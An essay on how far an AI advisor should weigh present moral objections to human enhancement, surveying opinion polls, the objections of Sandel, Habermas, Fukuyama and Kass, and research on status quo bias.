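# How much weight AI advisors should give present objections to human enhancement

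## Human enhancement, its opponents and the advisor's task

Human enhancement means intervening to improve a person's capacity or trait beyond what restoring health requires. A cochlear implant that gives a deaf person hearing is therapy, but an implant that let a hearing person pick up ultrasound would be enhancement. Methods include drugs that sharpen concentration, brain implants and changes to the genes of embryos. Many people think some of these are morally wrong.

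Someone who is considering such a step can now ask an AI system about it. An AI advisor here means a system that a person or institution consults about a decision but that does not make the decision. It has to report the moral objections, argue with them, leave them out, or let them change its recommendation. A present objection is a moral reason that a substantial number of people now hold against an enhancement. Its weight is how far it should change what the advisor says.

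### Where therapy ends

People define human enhancement differently. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), a large study of American opinion, counts pacemakers, organ transplants and laser eye surgery among the enhancements already in wide use. Most moral objections apply only to improvement, as opposed to treatment, and even that distinction is unclear in some cases.

Vaccines are a difficult case for anyone who thinks enhancement is suspect in itself. The recipient is healthy, so a vaccine restores nothing, but it lets the body fight off an infection that it could not have fought off before. That is an enhancement under a literal reading of the definition. Most people still consider vaccines medicine because their purpose is to prevent disease.

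Growth hormone raises a different difficulty. A textbook case in bioethics has two boys who will grow up equally short, one because his body makes too little of the hormone and the other because his parents are short. Only the first has a disease, but being short is no easier for the second, and the same injections would help both. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the hormone for very short children with no known deficiency, which made the injections an approved treatment for some children like the second boy, though nothing about the children had changed.

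Doctors prescribe the stimulant methylphenidate for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and healthy students take it to study longer. But attention varies by degrees, so two students with nearly the same attention can fall on opposite sides of the diagnostic cut-off, and the same pill is then treatment for one and enhancement for the other.

Embryo screening raises a different problem for the definition. Parents who choose one embryo over another decide which child will exist, but they don't improve anyone. People still debate screening as a form of enhancement because the aim may be a cleverer or taller child.

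### How many people object, and to what

In an October 2025 survey of 2,517 American adults, 45.4% agreed at least somewhat that "Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to edit the germline", while 31.8% disagreed and 22.7% took neither side (Renner, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Human Gene Editing*). The researchers had first explained that germline edits, which pass to a person's descendants, can both treat disease and enhance traits. On gene editing in general, 59.7% agreed that it "will cross boundaries that should never be crossed".

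These respondents were more torn than hostile. Although 85.7% thought gene editing was at least somewhat risky for society, 60.5% thought it was at least somewhat beneficial, so at least 46% thought both. No question separated treatment from enhancement, so we can't tell which of the two a respondent objected to.

Support depends heavily on purpose where pollsters ask about it. Progress Educational Trust's *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026) reports a survey of 8,688 people in the UK, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy in February 2026. Support for editing an embryo to remove a severe or life-threatening condition ranged from 46% in Italy to 55% in the Netherlands, though none of the four countries permits it. In the UK, support was 13 points lower when the condition was common and manageable. In the UK tables from Ipsos (2026), which did the fieldwork, 22% neither supported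 nor opposed editing for this milder kind of condition, and another 12% said they did not know.

Both of those uses concern disease. For improvement proper, the fullest figures are still Pew's from 2022.

| Use | In favour | Opposed | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing an embryo to eliminate a severe condition such as cystic fibrosis | 52% | 16% | Progress Educational Trust, UK |
| Editing an embryo to eliminate a manageable condition such as asthma | 39% | 25% | Progress Educational Trust, UK |
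| Gene editing to treat a serious disease a person already has | 71% | 10% | Pew Research Center, US |
| Gene editing to make a baby more attractive | 5% | 74% | Pew Research Center, US |
| Brain chip to let paralysed people move more | 77% | 8% | Pew Research Center, US |
| Brain chip to search the internet by thought | 25% | 42% | Pew Research Center, US |

When Pew Research Center asked about chips that would let people "far more quickly and accurately process information", 56% said their widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13% said it would be a good one, and 78% said they would not want such a chip themselves. In 2016, about two-thirds had said they would not want a similar enhancement, which Pew then described as "a much improved ability to concentrate and process information in everyday life". The wording changed, so the results are not strictly comparable, but they show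 no sign that resistance is fading.

At first sight, attitudes to embryo screening show the same split between health and traits. According to *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, 80.6% of an American sample approved of screening embryos for cancer risk and 76.5% for schizophrenia. In a US survey described in the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, only 30 to 36% approved of screening for traits.

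An experiment from August 2026 complicates this. In the University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, researchers divided 1,467 American adults into two groups. They asked one group whether they would test embryos for four attributes, and 79% said they would test for heart disease, 65% for low IQ, 58% for antisocial behaviour and 55% for vision impairment. The other group chose between pairs of embryos whose genetic information was already provided. A raised chance of heart disease made an embryo 40 percentage points less likely to be chosen, compared with 36 points for antisocial behaviour, 32 for low IQ and only 19 for vision impairment, a medical condition. A parallel study of 623 adults in China had similar results.

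So people who are uneasy about seeking this information will act on it once they have it. That is a problem for a rule that separates medical from non-medical traits. It is weaker evidence against the unease itself, because a person can consistently prefer never to face a choice and still choose when forced to. The choices were also hypothetical, and the researchers say the scenarios greatly overstated how well behavioural traits can be predicted.

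Poll figures for opposition depend heavily on how the pollster sets up the question. Medical Xpress (2024) reported a survey in which some respondents read a list of concerns about embryo screening before giving their opinion. Their approval was 28 points lower than that of the other respondents, and their uncertainty was 24 points higher. The setup of the question may also have affected the result in *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025), which reports that four in five voters have at least some concerns. Its publisher, the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), is a think tank that wants restrictions, and it does not give the wording of its question.

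### Who is asking

Americans seem more willing to accept AI as an advisor than as a decision-maker, at least in medicine. For *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable, and most wanted a human to review what it does. The researchers did not ask about moral advice. How much weight an advisor should give other people's objections depends a good deal on whose decision it is, and three situations cover most cases.

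In the simplest case, an adult asks about their own body, such as a healthy programmer who is curious about an implant or a stimulant. The 78% who would not want a brain chip have expressed a preference about themselves, which is not an objection to the programmer having one. The 56% who think widespread use would be bad for society do object, but their objection applies to one programmer only to the extent that the programmer's choice adds to the general trend.

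Parents deciding for a future child are in a different position because the person most affected cannot consent. In a Pew Research Center survey, 53% said gene editing to reduce disease risk would be more acceptable if only consenting adults could have it. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, describes companies that already sell parents polygenic screening, which adds up thousands of small genetic variants to estimate an embryo's risks and traits. One charges $2,500 an embryo on top of an IVF cycle that starts at around $15,000. Another sells a package for about $40,000 and advertises with a sample report that includes the line "IQ: +2 points". In December 2025 the ethics and practice committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that such screening was unproven and that clinics should not use it for now.

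An AI advisor may also be asked to help a public body set a rule. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York startup that hopes to show that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Suppose a legislative committee asks an AI advisor whether to keep the ban on gene-edited babies. Here the objectors are the people who will live under the rule, and many of them voted for the committee's members.

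### Four ways an objection can carry weight

An objection can be evidence of danger. In a Pew Research Center survey, 78% of respondents said brain chips would probably or definitely come into use before anyone fully understood their effects on health. An advisor can check that prediction against trials and the record of earlier devices. Where good trials exist, the majority's worry adds little evidence. It may add more on matters that trials do not measure, such as what employers would start to expect of their staff.

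Widespread opposition to an act can also be evidence that the act is wrong, much as agreement among many witnesses is evidence of what happened. The number of people who object matters less than whether they reached their judgments independently and knew what they were judging. A thousand people repeating the same sermon or science fiction film have not made a thousand independent judgments. Only 5% of Pew's respondents had heard a lot about brain chips for cognitive enhancement.

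Some objectors are entitled to a say whether or not they are right, just as a badly informed voter's ballot still counts. The weight of this entitlement depends on whose decision it is. It matters a great deal when a legislature is writing a statute and hardly at all when an adult is choosing a legal drug. The public has mixed views about its own role. In the survey by Renner and colleagues, 50.2% thought it very or extremely important to involve citizens in the development of human gene editing, while 61.4% said the same about involving university scientists and 24.3% about religious organisations. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), who surveyed 6,823 Americans about embryo screening and editing, sensibly argue that public views should influence policy but do not by themselves determine which policy is appropriate.

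Lastly, an objection is evidence of how other people will behave. They may shun or sue the person who goes ahead, or vote to close the clinic, and an advisor that leaves this out gives bad advice even if every objector is mistaken. Approval matters for the same reason. In a single sentence of a questionnaire, Meyer and colleagues told some participants that nine in ten people in their position used a service and told others that one in ten did. Those given the higher figure said they were 4 to 5 points more likely to use it themselves, a small effect that held for gene editing, embryo screening and ordinary exam coaching.

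The same objection can deserve very different weight on these counts. According to Pew Research Center, 63% of Americans say that brain chips for faster thinking would be "meddling with nature" and would cross a line. This is weak evidence that the chips are dangerous. A chip that helps a paralysed person move also requires brain surgery, and 77% favour it, so fear of surgery can hardly explain the whole objection. It may explain part of it, because a risk worth taking in order to walk may not be worth taking in order to think faster. But if the person asking is a devout engineer whose friends and family all belong to the same church, the objection is a strong forecast of what the engineer will hear at home, since 81% of highly religious Americans see such chips as meddling with nature. The advisor should therefore mention it. If a legislature were asking, the 63% would matter as constituents,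 even if they knew little about the technology.

### Two opposed answers

One view is that an AI advisor should respect present objections by describing them as reasons and letting them count against the enhancement. The best short argument for this is that people often recognise a wrong before they can explain it, so an advisor that waits for a finished argument ignores evidence when it is most useful, before anyone has done something irreversible.

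The other answer is that the advisor should discount much of the opposition as bias, chiefly status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is the existing one. The best short argument for this answer is the change in opinion on IVF. Meyer and colleagues recall that in 1969 a Harris poll found most Americans opposed to it. In 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born, the same poll found more than 60% in favour. If one healthy baby can remove an objection, the objection probably never had a deep basis, and an advisor that deferred to it would have discouraged infertile couples from having children for no good reason. Someone who gives the first answer can reply that the birth was evidence people lacked in 1969, and that they were right to worry until they had it.

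## The main objections and what each could show

The five best-known objections to human enhancement rest on quite different premises, and evidence can test only some of them. How far new evidence should move us therefore depends on the objection. The birth of a healthy baby, for example, addresses a worry about safety but not the belief that parents should never choose their children's traits.

### Unfairness, and gains that cancel out

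People who call enhancement unfair usually mean either that the rich may buy better memories that the poor can't afford, or that everyone may buy them and the gain may vanish. Height can illustrate the second objection. If a few boys in a class take growth hormone and end up two inches taller, they may have an edge at basketball. If every boy does it, the coach picks the same team, and every family has paid for years of injections. Economists call such a good positional, because its value to one person depends on how much of it other people have.

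The philosopher Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, opposes enhancement but thinks the complaints about sport and height are not fundamental. He argues that some athletes have always had better genes than others and we don't consider their competitions unfair, so enhanced differences would be no worse than natural ones if the method were safe and open to all. For height, a government could pay for poor people's treatment, tax people who buy extra inches, and compensate those who become relatively shorter.

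This is a bit hasty, because the two remedies conflict. A subsidy fixes unequal access by letting more people use an enhancement, but the more people use it, the more their gains cancel out. The competition may also have no natural end. The American approval of growth hormone for healthy children covers those whose predicted height is in the lowest 1%, and some children will always be in that group, however tall the population grows.

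Few enhancements are as purely positional as height, though. A stronger immune system keeps you well however healthy your neighbours are. Better memory is partly positional, because it helps a student win one of a fixed number of places at medical school. But once she is a doctor, it also helps her remember which drugs are dangerous together, which benefits her patients.

The objection that gains cancel out succeeds against a particular enhancement if most of its value comes from outranking other people, and if those who would rather abstain feel they have to keep up. Both are matters of fact. An economist could check whether a generation that grew taller than its parents earned more because of it, or whether height raised earnings only for people who were tall for their generation. Familiarity would do little to weaken this objection, because a family that no longer minds the injections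 still has to pay for them.

### Children who cannot answer back

In *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Habermas (2003) accepts that parents shape their children. A father who wants his daughter to be a violinist has to coax her, praise her and pay for lessons, and she can argue, sulk and eventually give up the violin. Even after a bad upbringing, an adult can work out what her parents were doing and free herself from it. But she can't argue with a genetic change made for the same purpose, which Habermas calls "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact".

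Habermas expects two harms. The daughter may stop seeing herself as the sole author of her life, because someone else's plan shaped her body. She will also never be able to reverse her relation to her designers, since she cannot design them in return, and Habermas thinks a community of equals depends on people being able, in principle, to change places. The objection doesn't apply to treating a disease, because a doctor can presume that the future patient would agree to avoid a terrible illness, whereas nobody can presume that she would agree to be given a talent for mathematics.

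The harm to the daughter's view of herself comes from learning what her parents did, so none of this requires genes to determine how a life goes.

Habermas reports that Thomas Nagel, Thomas McCarthy and others asked him why it should matter to a person whether her genes came from chance or from a designer, since she chose them in neither case. Sandel makes the same point, and adds that a child's lack of consent can't explain why people are also uneasy about adults who enhance themselves. Another critic, Dieter Birnbacher, doubted that anyone would later reject a general advantage such as a better memory or more intelligence. Habermas answers that a good memory can be a curse and that parents cannot know how any gift will turn out. That is true, but an ordinary memory can be a curse too, and parents who don't intervene are also taking a chance.

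Habermas accepts that if ambitious parents drilled a small child into a tennis champion, with effects as permanent as those of any gene, this would be wrong for the same reason as genetic enhancement. His answer is consistent, but it suggests that what matters most is how tightly an intervention ties a child to one kind of life. A gene for general good health hardly limits her at all. His objection also applies less strongly to embryo screening than to editing, because parents who pick an embryo haven't changed its genes, although Habermas dislikes selection too.

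Researchers could test the psychological half of the argument by interviewing designed people once they had grown up. They can't do this yet because the first people whose genes were edited before birth, twins born in China in 2018, are still too young to interview.

Habermas himself asks why people should not get used to designing children, as they eventually did to the ideas of Copernicus and Darwin. If they did, critics might stop objecting. More importantly, designed children who thought no more about their origins than most people do about theirs would not have suffered the injury he feared. The objection about power would remain, because even a contented daughter would never have had a chance to answer her designers. If they chose a placid temperament for her, her contentment is poor evidence that they did nothing wrong. We can't determine by empirical study how much that should matter.

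### Openness to what is given

Sandel thinks something would be wrong with enhancement even if it were safe, open to everyone and no threat to a child's freedom. He argues that it expresses a "drive to mastery", a wish to bring everything under our control, and leaves no room to appreciate talents as gifts. He is most concerned with parents. We choose our friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but we take our children as they come, and he thinks this teaches us what the theologian William F. May called an "openness to the unbidden". In his view, parents who choose a child's traits lose some of that openness even if the child does well.

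For readers who find this too religious, Sandel also predicts that people will be blamed for more as they gain more control over their traits. A coach who now scolds a player for standing in the wrong place may one day scold him for being too short. Sandel also expects solidarity to shrink. The successful share their wealth partly because they sense that their talents were luck, and they will feel they owe less if they come to see those talents as their own achievement.

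The prediction about blame is convincing, and it has already come true on a small scale. Sandel mentions sports teams on which players who took no stimulants were criticized for "playing naked". Habermas reaches the same conclusion by arguing that once parents can choose a child's genes, leaving them to chance is also a decision, which the child can hold against them.

The prediction about solidarity is weaker. A girl whose parents bought her a better memory did nothing to earn it, so she has as much reason as anyone to think herself lucky, and perhaps more, since she could know that they paid for it.

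The complaint about attitudes has a different difficulty, because parents can enhance a child without having the attitude in question, or have it without enhancing. One couple might edit a gene out of anxious kindness and love the child just as much if the edit failed. Another might leave the genes alone and make a six-year-old practise the piano for five hours a day. Sandel condemns the second couple too, and says that genetic enhancement is similar in spirit to this sort of "hyperparenting". But then his objection is to a style of parenting, which gives little reason to single out a technology. He also needs a firm line between improvement and healing, which he says honours nature, and vaccines and growth hormone show how hard that line is to draw. To answer the reversal test, he would also have to explain why the present level of a talent deserves this respect.

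Sandel's objection succeeds only if enhancement produces or expresses this attitude in most of the people who use it, and if the attitude is bad even where nobody ends up worse off. Researchers could study the first claim by following parents who had screened their embryos and observing how they reacted when a child disappointed them. In the Oxford experiment on embryo choice, people readily used genetic information that many others would not have sought. This fits Sandel's picture fairly well, because people who valued not having to choose would behave this way. The second claim is a judgment about what makes a good parent, so data won't settle it.

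Familiarity with enhancement could easily weaken this objection. Sandel could reasonably say that this proved nothing, because people who have lost a sense of giftedness won't miss it. But he could not count the loss of opposition as support either, because a mistaken objection would fade in the same way.

### Human nature and equal rights

The political scientist Fukuyama (2002), in *Our Posthuman Future*, worries more about politics than about parents. He begins with Thomas Jefferson's remark that nature has not made some people with saddles on their backs and others booted and spurred to ride them. When Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, women and Black Americans had no political rights, because those in power thought they lacked the intelligence or character for them. In Fukuyama's account, they gained rights as people came to see that human beings are much alike underneath.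 If rich families can write their advantages into their children's genes, that likeness may end, and the case for equal rights that rests on it may disappear too.

Fukuyama (2004) argues in *Transhumanism* that equal rights rest on a shared human essence that "dwarfs manifest differences in skin color, beauty, and even intelligence". This creates a problem for his own argument, because people already differ greatly in intelligence. If the essence dwarfs those differences, a moderate boost to some people's intelligence should leave it intact, so only a huge and very uneven change could do the damage he fears.

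Even then, rights may depend on passing a threshold, such as being able to suffer and make choices, rather than on people being alike. Both enhanced and unenhanced people would pass that threshold, just as chess champions and weak players do now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who favours enhancement, similarly argues in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that dignity depends on what a being is and could become, not on how it got that way.

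In an interview with the podcaster Joseph Walker, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History* (2025), Fukuyama still held that rights rest on human nature. He thought it more likely that elites would separate themselves genetically than that anyone would deliberately breed an underclass. His best evidence is that poor people in the Middle Ages were shorter than aristocrats because they ate badly, which he thinks strengthened the belief that they should have a lower political rank. The example supports his fear about how people would behave, but it doesn't show that rights depend on likeness, because the aristocrats were wrong about the peasants. It does give us reason to fear prejudice among the enhanced, and historians and psychologists can study when differences in ability turn into contempt.

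Fukuyama's second argument is that good and bad traits come as a package, so removing the bad ones would have side effects. Without aggression, he says, we could not defend ourselves, and without jealousy we would not love. In *Sorry Our Souls Just Died* (2002), he concedes that biotechnology may turn out to be harmless, but he expects it to mix obvious benefits with subtle harms, such as a drug that lifts depression but also reduces creativity. Geneticists and drug trials would have to test this trait by trait, and the argument gives no reason to expect that the present mix of traits is the best one. In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama himself asks why dignity should mean keeping emotional responses that evolution produced by accident.

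The public seems to care whether an enhancement stays within the human range. In *Treatments Approved, Boosts Eschewed* (2022), Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues ran six experiments in which people judged stories about brain implants for memory, intelligence or emotional stability. Participants generally approved of implants that treated an ailment, and even of those that raised a person to the best level humans reach. They objected more when an implant took someone beyond that level, so they drew the line near the top of the human range, well past the point where therapy ends. These findings don't settle whether that line is morally important.

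Getting used to enhanced people would reduce people's horror but might increase the political danger. Citizens who grew up with two visibly different classes could find it natural to rank them, as medieval people apparently did.

### Repugnance

Many people who oppose enhancement could not give any of these arguments. They can say only that they find the idea of a designed baby revolting. The bioethicist Leon Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, thinks they may be seeing something the arguments miss.

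Kass was writing about human cloning, soon after the birth of Dolly the sheep, but he was also thinking about enhancement. In the same essay he found it disquieting to think of children as "artful products perfectible by genetic engineering". In later testimony to Congress, which included the essay *Preventing a Brave New World*, he said that a "eugenic revolution" would begin once laboratories produced cloned embryos.

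Kass concedes that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that used to revolt them. He then asks us to think about incest between a father and his daughter. Nearly everyone recoils from it even if both consent, but it's hard to say why. The risk of birth defects, which people tend to mention, can't be the whole reason, because hardly anyone would find the act acceptable if the daughter could not conceive. Kass concludes that failing to explain a revulsion does not discredit it. He puts cloning in the same category, treats widespread horror as evidence of a real violation, and says the burden of argument "must fall entirely" on those who want to dismiss that horror.

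A moral feeling may be right before anyone can explain it, as often happens with language. English speakers notice at once that "a red big ball" sounds wrong, though few can state the rule for adjective order, which they picked up from thousands of examples. Moral feeling may work in a similar way. Someone who has watched parents value a child for her trophies may recoil from a price list for embryos because it reminds her of that, long before she has worked out the resemblance. If so, her feeling carries information that someone may later be able to put into an argument.

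Harry (2007), a contributor to the blog Crooked Timber, describes something like this in *The Case Against Perfection*, a post about Sandel's book of that name. Harry recalls having an instinct against choosing children's traits, but without "any real reasons" for it. By the time Harry read Sandel, the instinct had hardened into a view and Harry was ready to agree with him. We would expect this whether Harry had found an argument for a sound intuition or a respectable defence for a prejudice.

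The comparison with language also has a limit. Children who put adjectives in the wrong order hear the right order every day, so their sense of what sounds right improves. Nobody has had this sort of feedback about edited children. Our feelings about incest are based on a great deal of human experience, including experience of what it does to families, but we have to base our feelings about embryo editing on other cases, and we may draw the wrong lessons from them.

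Critics reply that disgust is too crude for this work. It probably evolved to keep us away from disease and spoiled food, and it often responds to harmless things. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues found that people were reluctant to drink juice after an experimenter had dipped a dead, sterilised cockroach in it. BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* describes a Finnish bioethicist's similar attack and the wider complaint that public policy should rest on reason, not on evolved responses to dangers such as spiders.

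The evolutionary point is weaker than it looks, since fear of heights also evolved and is often a good guide. The historical point is stronger. People have felt disgust at mixed-race couples, gay men and members of lower castes, and many were sure they were perceiving a deep wrong that needed no justification. A mistaken revulsion feels the same as a wise one to the person who has it. Kass himself objected to IVF in its early days.

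Kass lists mutilating a corpse among the things that rightly horrify us. Medical students cut up corpses in training, and many feel sick the first time and then get used to it. Few people think this makes them worse human beings. *Gross Prissy Bioethics of Leon Kass* makes a similar point about a young brain scientist who kills frogs for her research and may go home and cry about it. She has not lost her humanity by overcoming her squeamishness. Anyone can state how dissection differs from mutilation. The donor agreed, the purpose is good and the students treat the body with respect. Revulsion at mutilation does respond to something real, but people can also feel revulsion at dissection, so the feeling alone can't distinguish the two.

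The most obvious way to tell an insight from a misfire is to correct people's facts and see what remains. Kass lists the mass production of look-alikes among the things that repel people about cloning. Elsewhere in the essay, he says that mass production is not an immediate worry and that a clone of Mel Gibson would be born hairless and toothless like any other baby. Whatever part of the horror came from imagining mass-produced look-alikes should disappear once people learn this.

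We can also test a revulsion by changing one feature of a case at a time. If it weakens when the person consents or the purpose becomes kinder, it is responding to things that matter morally. It probably isn't if it varies with how much blood the description mentions. Independent agreement also counts, and Kass reports the same words from believers and atheists.

Finally, when someone can state the reason for their revulsion, we can see which enhancements it applies to. A friend asked Kass whether he would defend asexual reproduction if humans had always reproduced that way. Kass first denied that there could have been human life without sex, which rather avoids the question. But he also argued that a creature that needs a mate has to look outward, towards another being, and that in humans this can become love. Whether or not that is a persuasive objection to cloning, it does not apply to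 a drug that improves memory, so someone revolted by the drug will need a different reason.

Experiments on why people disapprove give the critics some support. In *What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) tested reactions to a story about copying a person's mind into a computer, in four studies with 952 participants in total. People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned the copying more, and so did people who cared a lot about purity. It's hard to see how being easily disgusted by sex could help someone judge mind uploading. However, the result is a correlation, and it may not carry over to enhancements such as pills, because uploading is much stranger.

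*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies in which healthy young people were far more reluctant to take a drug that improved a trait they considered fundamental to who they were, such as ease in company, than one that improved a trait like memory. This suggests a worry about losing oneself, which is different from disgust. The gap disappeared when an advertising slogan presented the same drug as enabling people to be who they really were. The studies can't show whether the slogan changed what people believed the drug would do to them, in which case their reluctance was open to reasons, or whether the reluctance was never very firm. Moral judgments predicted whether people wanted a drug to be legal but not whether they would take it, so a person's own reluctance is a poor measure of moral objection.

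Kass makes his claim in a milder form in a later interview, The Aquila Report's *Leon Kass The Meaning of the Gosnell Trial*, where he calls repugnance "some kind of wake-up call" that contains a "germ of insight". This version requires only that repugnance be right often enough to be worth investigating, and the case of the corpse suggests that it is. An advisor that accepted the milder claim would ask what the feeling might be responding to and then check whether the enhancement has that feature. We would be justified in putting the whole burden of proof on the other side, as Kass did in 1998, only if we knew that widespread revulsion at new technologies is usually right, and nobody has shown that.

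Revulsion is the objection that familiarity alone can most easily weaken. Kass recognized this when he quoted Dostoyevsky's Raskolnikov, "man gets used to everything-the beast!" He complained that films, cartoons and jokes had made people more accepting of cloning, and he was right that losing a feeling this way doesn't show it was mistaken. But stories can also create revulsion without teaching anyone anything, and novels and films had been frightening people with clones for decades before Dolly the sheep. Laakasuo and colleagues found that people who knew a lot of science fiction were more accepting of mind uploading. The stories may have worn down a sound instinct or dispelled a groundless fear, or people who already like such ideas may read more science fiction.

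## Status quo bias and whether it is an error

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, argue that status quo bias may account for much of the opposition to enhancement. An AI advisor could discount objections on this ground only if the bias affects moral judgments about enhancement, as well as choices between investments or insurance plans, and only if it is a mistake. Psychologists have good evidence that the bias exists, but these two further claims are much less secure.

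### How experimenters detect the bias

Someone who stays in an old job may just like it better than the alternatives, so keeping what one has isn't evidence of bias. Experimenters test for bias by offering the same options to different groups and telling only some groups that one option is the status quo. If this makes the option more popular, people's tastes can't explain the difference.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, put hypothetical decisions to 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. Some students read that a great-uncle had left them a large sum of money, and they chose among four investments. Others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of the four, and that switching would cost them almost nothing. In the first version, 32% of students chose municipal bonds. In the second, 47% chose them when the money was already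 in municipal bonds, and 21% did when it was already in something else.

The pattern was similar when students divided a national safety budget between safer cars and safer highways.

| Cars–highways split | Chose it when it was the existing split | Chose it when no split was marked | Chose it when another split was the existing one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70–30 | 52% | 18% | 16% |
| 60–40 | 37% | 21% | 6% |
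| 50–50 | 32% | 21% | 24% |
| 30–70 | 54% | 39% | 28% |

Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled their questions to estimate the size of the effect. If a share *n* of people choose an option when no option is presented as the status quo, about 0.17 + 0.83*n* choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83*n* choose it when another option is. Being the status quo therefore helps unpopular options more than popular ones. It raises an option that would attract 10% to about 25%, but one that would attract 80% only to about 83%.

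Whenever a question had an existing option, that option was listed first, so people may have chosen it partly because of its position. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) registered their plans in advance and shuffled the options when they repeated two of the questions with 311 Americans and then four with another 316. The bias appeared again for the safety budget, the investments and a choice of academic jobs, but they found little or no sign of it when people chose the colour of a new car.

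The failure may reflect how the existing option came about in each question. In the car question, a dealer happens to have a car in one colour, and the buyer only has to ask for another. In the budget question, where the bias was strongest, a national commission has presumably chosen the present split for some reason. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had conceded that a student could sensibly keep the existing split on that assumption. Xiao and colleagues suggest much the same, though their data could not test it. If they are right, the questionnaire partly measures reasonable trust in whoever decided last time.

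Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment with real objects in which students filled in a questionnaire and received either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate. They could then swap by raising a card, and about 90% kept what they had. If equal numbers received each gift at random, half should have wanted to swap whatever their tastes, because even if every student preferred chocolate, half of them would have been holding a mug.

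Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have grown fond of their gifts in those few minutes, which would not be a mistake. Some may also have cared too little about the difference to raise a card.

Fondness is less likely to explain the results of a Californian survey of electricity customers. The customers had either reliable or unreliable service, and each chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable kind. But nobody had assigned these households to their service at random, and people adapt to what they have. A family used to power cuts may own a generator and know that an evening without light is bearable, and a family that has never had a power cut may keep a freezer full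 of food that would spoil in one.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real choices, using Harvard's health insurance records. Among employees aged 32 to 41, the old Blue Cross plan covered 33.0% of those who had joined before 1980 and 12.4% of new employees. Only about 3% of employees changed plans in a typical year. But when Blue Cross offered a cheaper version that still let people choose their doctors, many of its members moved to it. They had probably stayed with the old plan partly to keep their doctors, which is a good reason to stay.

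### Three causes that deserve different treatment

Psychologists trace the bias partly to loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Bostrom and Ord illustrate it with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% of participants preferred the certain option. When other participants read that the same option meant 400 deaths, only 22% chose it.

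Since the outcomes were identical, they couldn't justify the difference. Enhancement rarely involves identical outcomes. A couple who edit an embryo might gain a healthier child but lose the experience of accepting their child as it comes, and these are different things. Caring more about the loss may be wrong, but it isn't inconsistent. Loss aversion also explains only part of the bias, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser found it in questions that mentioned neither gains nor losses.

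Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. It usually favours the status quo, because keeping things as they are usually takes no action. But if a ban on editing embryos were due to lapse unless a legislature renewed it, status quo bias would favour renewing the ban, while omission bias would favour letting it lapse.

*Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* (Caviola, Mannino and colleagues, 2014) describes Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron's finding that parents were often reluctant to vaccinate a child even though the disease was more dangerous than the vaccine. Their reluctance looks like a mistake, because the same child bears both risks and the parents want that child to be safe.

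The tendency is harder to call a mistake when the harm would fall on someone else. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) imagines that you could save two drowning strangers only by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. People who refuse usually understand that more people will die, but they think they owe their mother something special, or that killing is worse than letting die. An objection to a safe edit that would spare a child a disease resembles the vaccine case. An objection to a drug that gives its users an edge over everyone else is a little closer to the lifebuoy case, because some of the harm would fall on other people.

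The psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall identify a third cause, the unthinking assumption that whatever exists is good and that whatever has existed longer is better. They distinguish this from familiarity, which can make people like something whether or not they think about its age. The assumption is often sensible for customs and institutions, because earlier generations could drop the ones that failed. It is less sensible for the average human memory, which nobody chose after comparing it with alternatives.

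The bioethicist Joel Janhonen is more sympathetic to status quo bias in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*. He argues that our unease about change evolved because we seldom foresee the indirect effects of what we do, and he agrees with Kass that a feeling we can't explain may still be right. This is a fair warning about changes that nobody could undo, such as heritable genetic edits, but a much weaker objection to an adult trying a well-studied drug that they can stop taking. Janhonen concludes that the bias usefully favours slow change over rapid change, which is compatible with a good deal of enhancement.

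### From mugs to morals

None of these experiments was about enhancement. Caviola and colleagues apply the research to drugs and other methods of improving thought, and name seven biases that may distort opinion about these methods. One, optimism about risks, would make people too favourable to enhancement. But because more of the well-documented biases seem to work against enhancement than for it, they conclude that public attitudes are probably too negative.

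This doesn't follow, since one strong bias in favour could outweigh several weak ones against, and psychologists may have looked harder for some kinds of bias than for others. The article is theoretical, and its authors call their list speculative. They accept that a bias can't refute an objection, and they think the common worries are at least partly justified, above all the worry about long-term safety.

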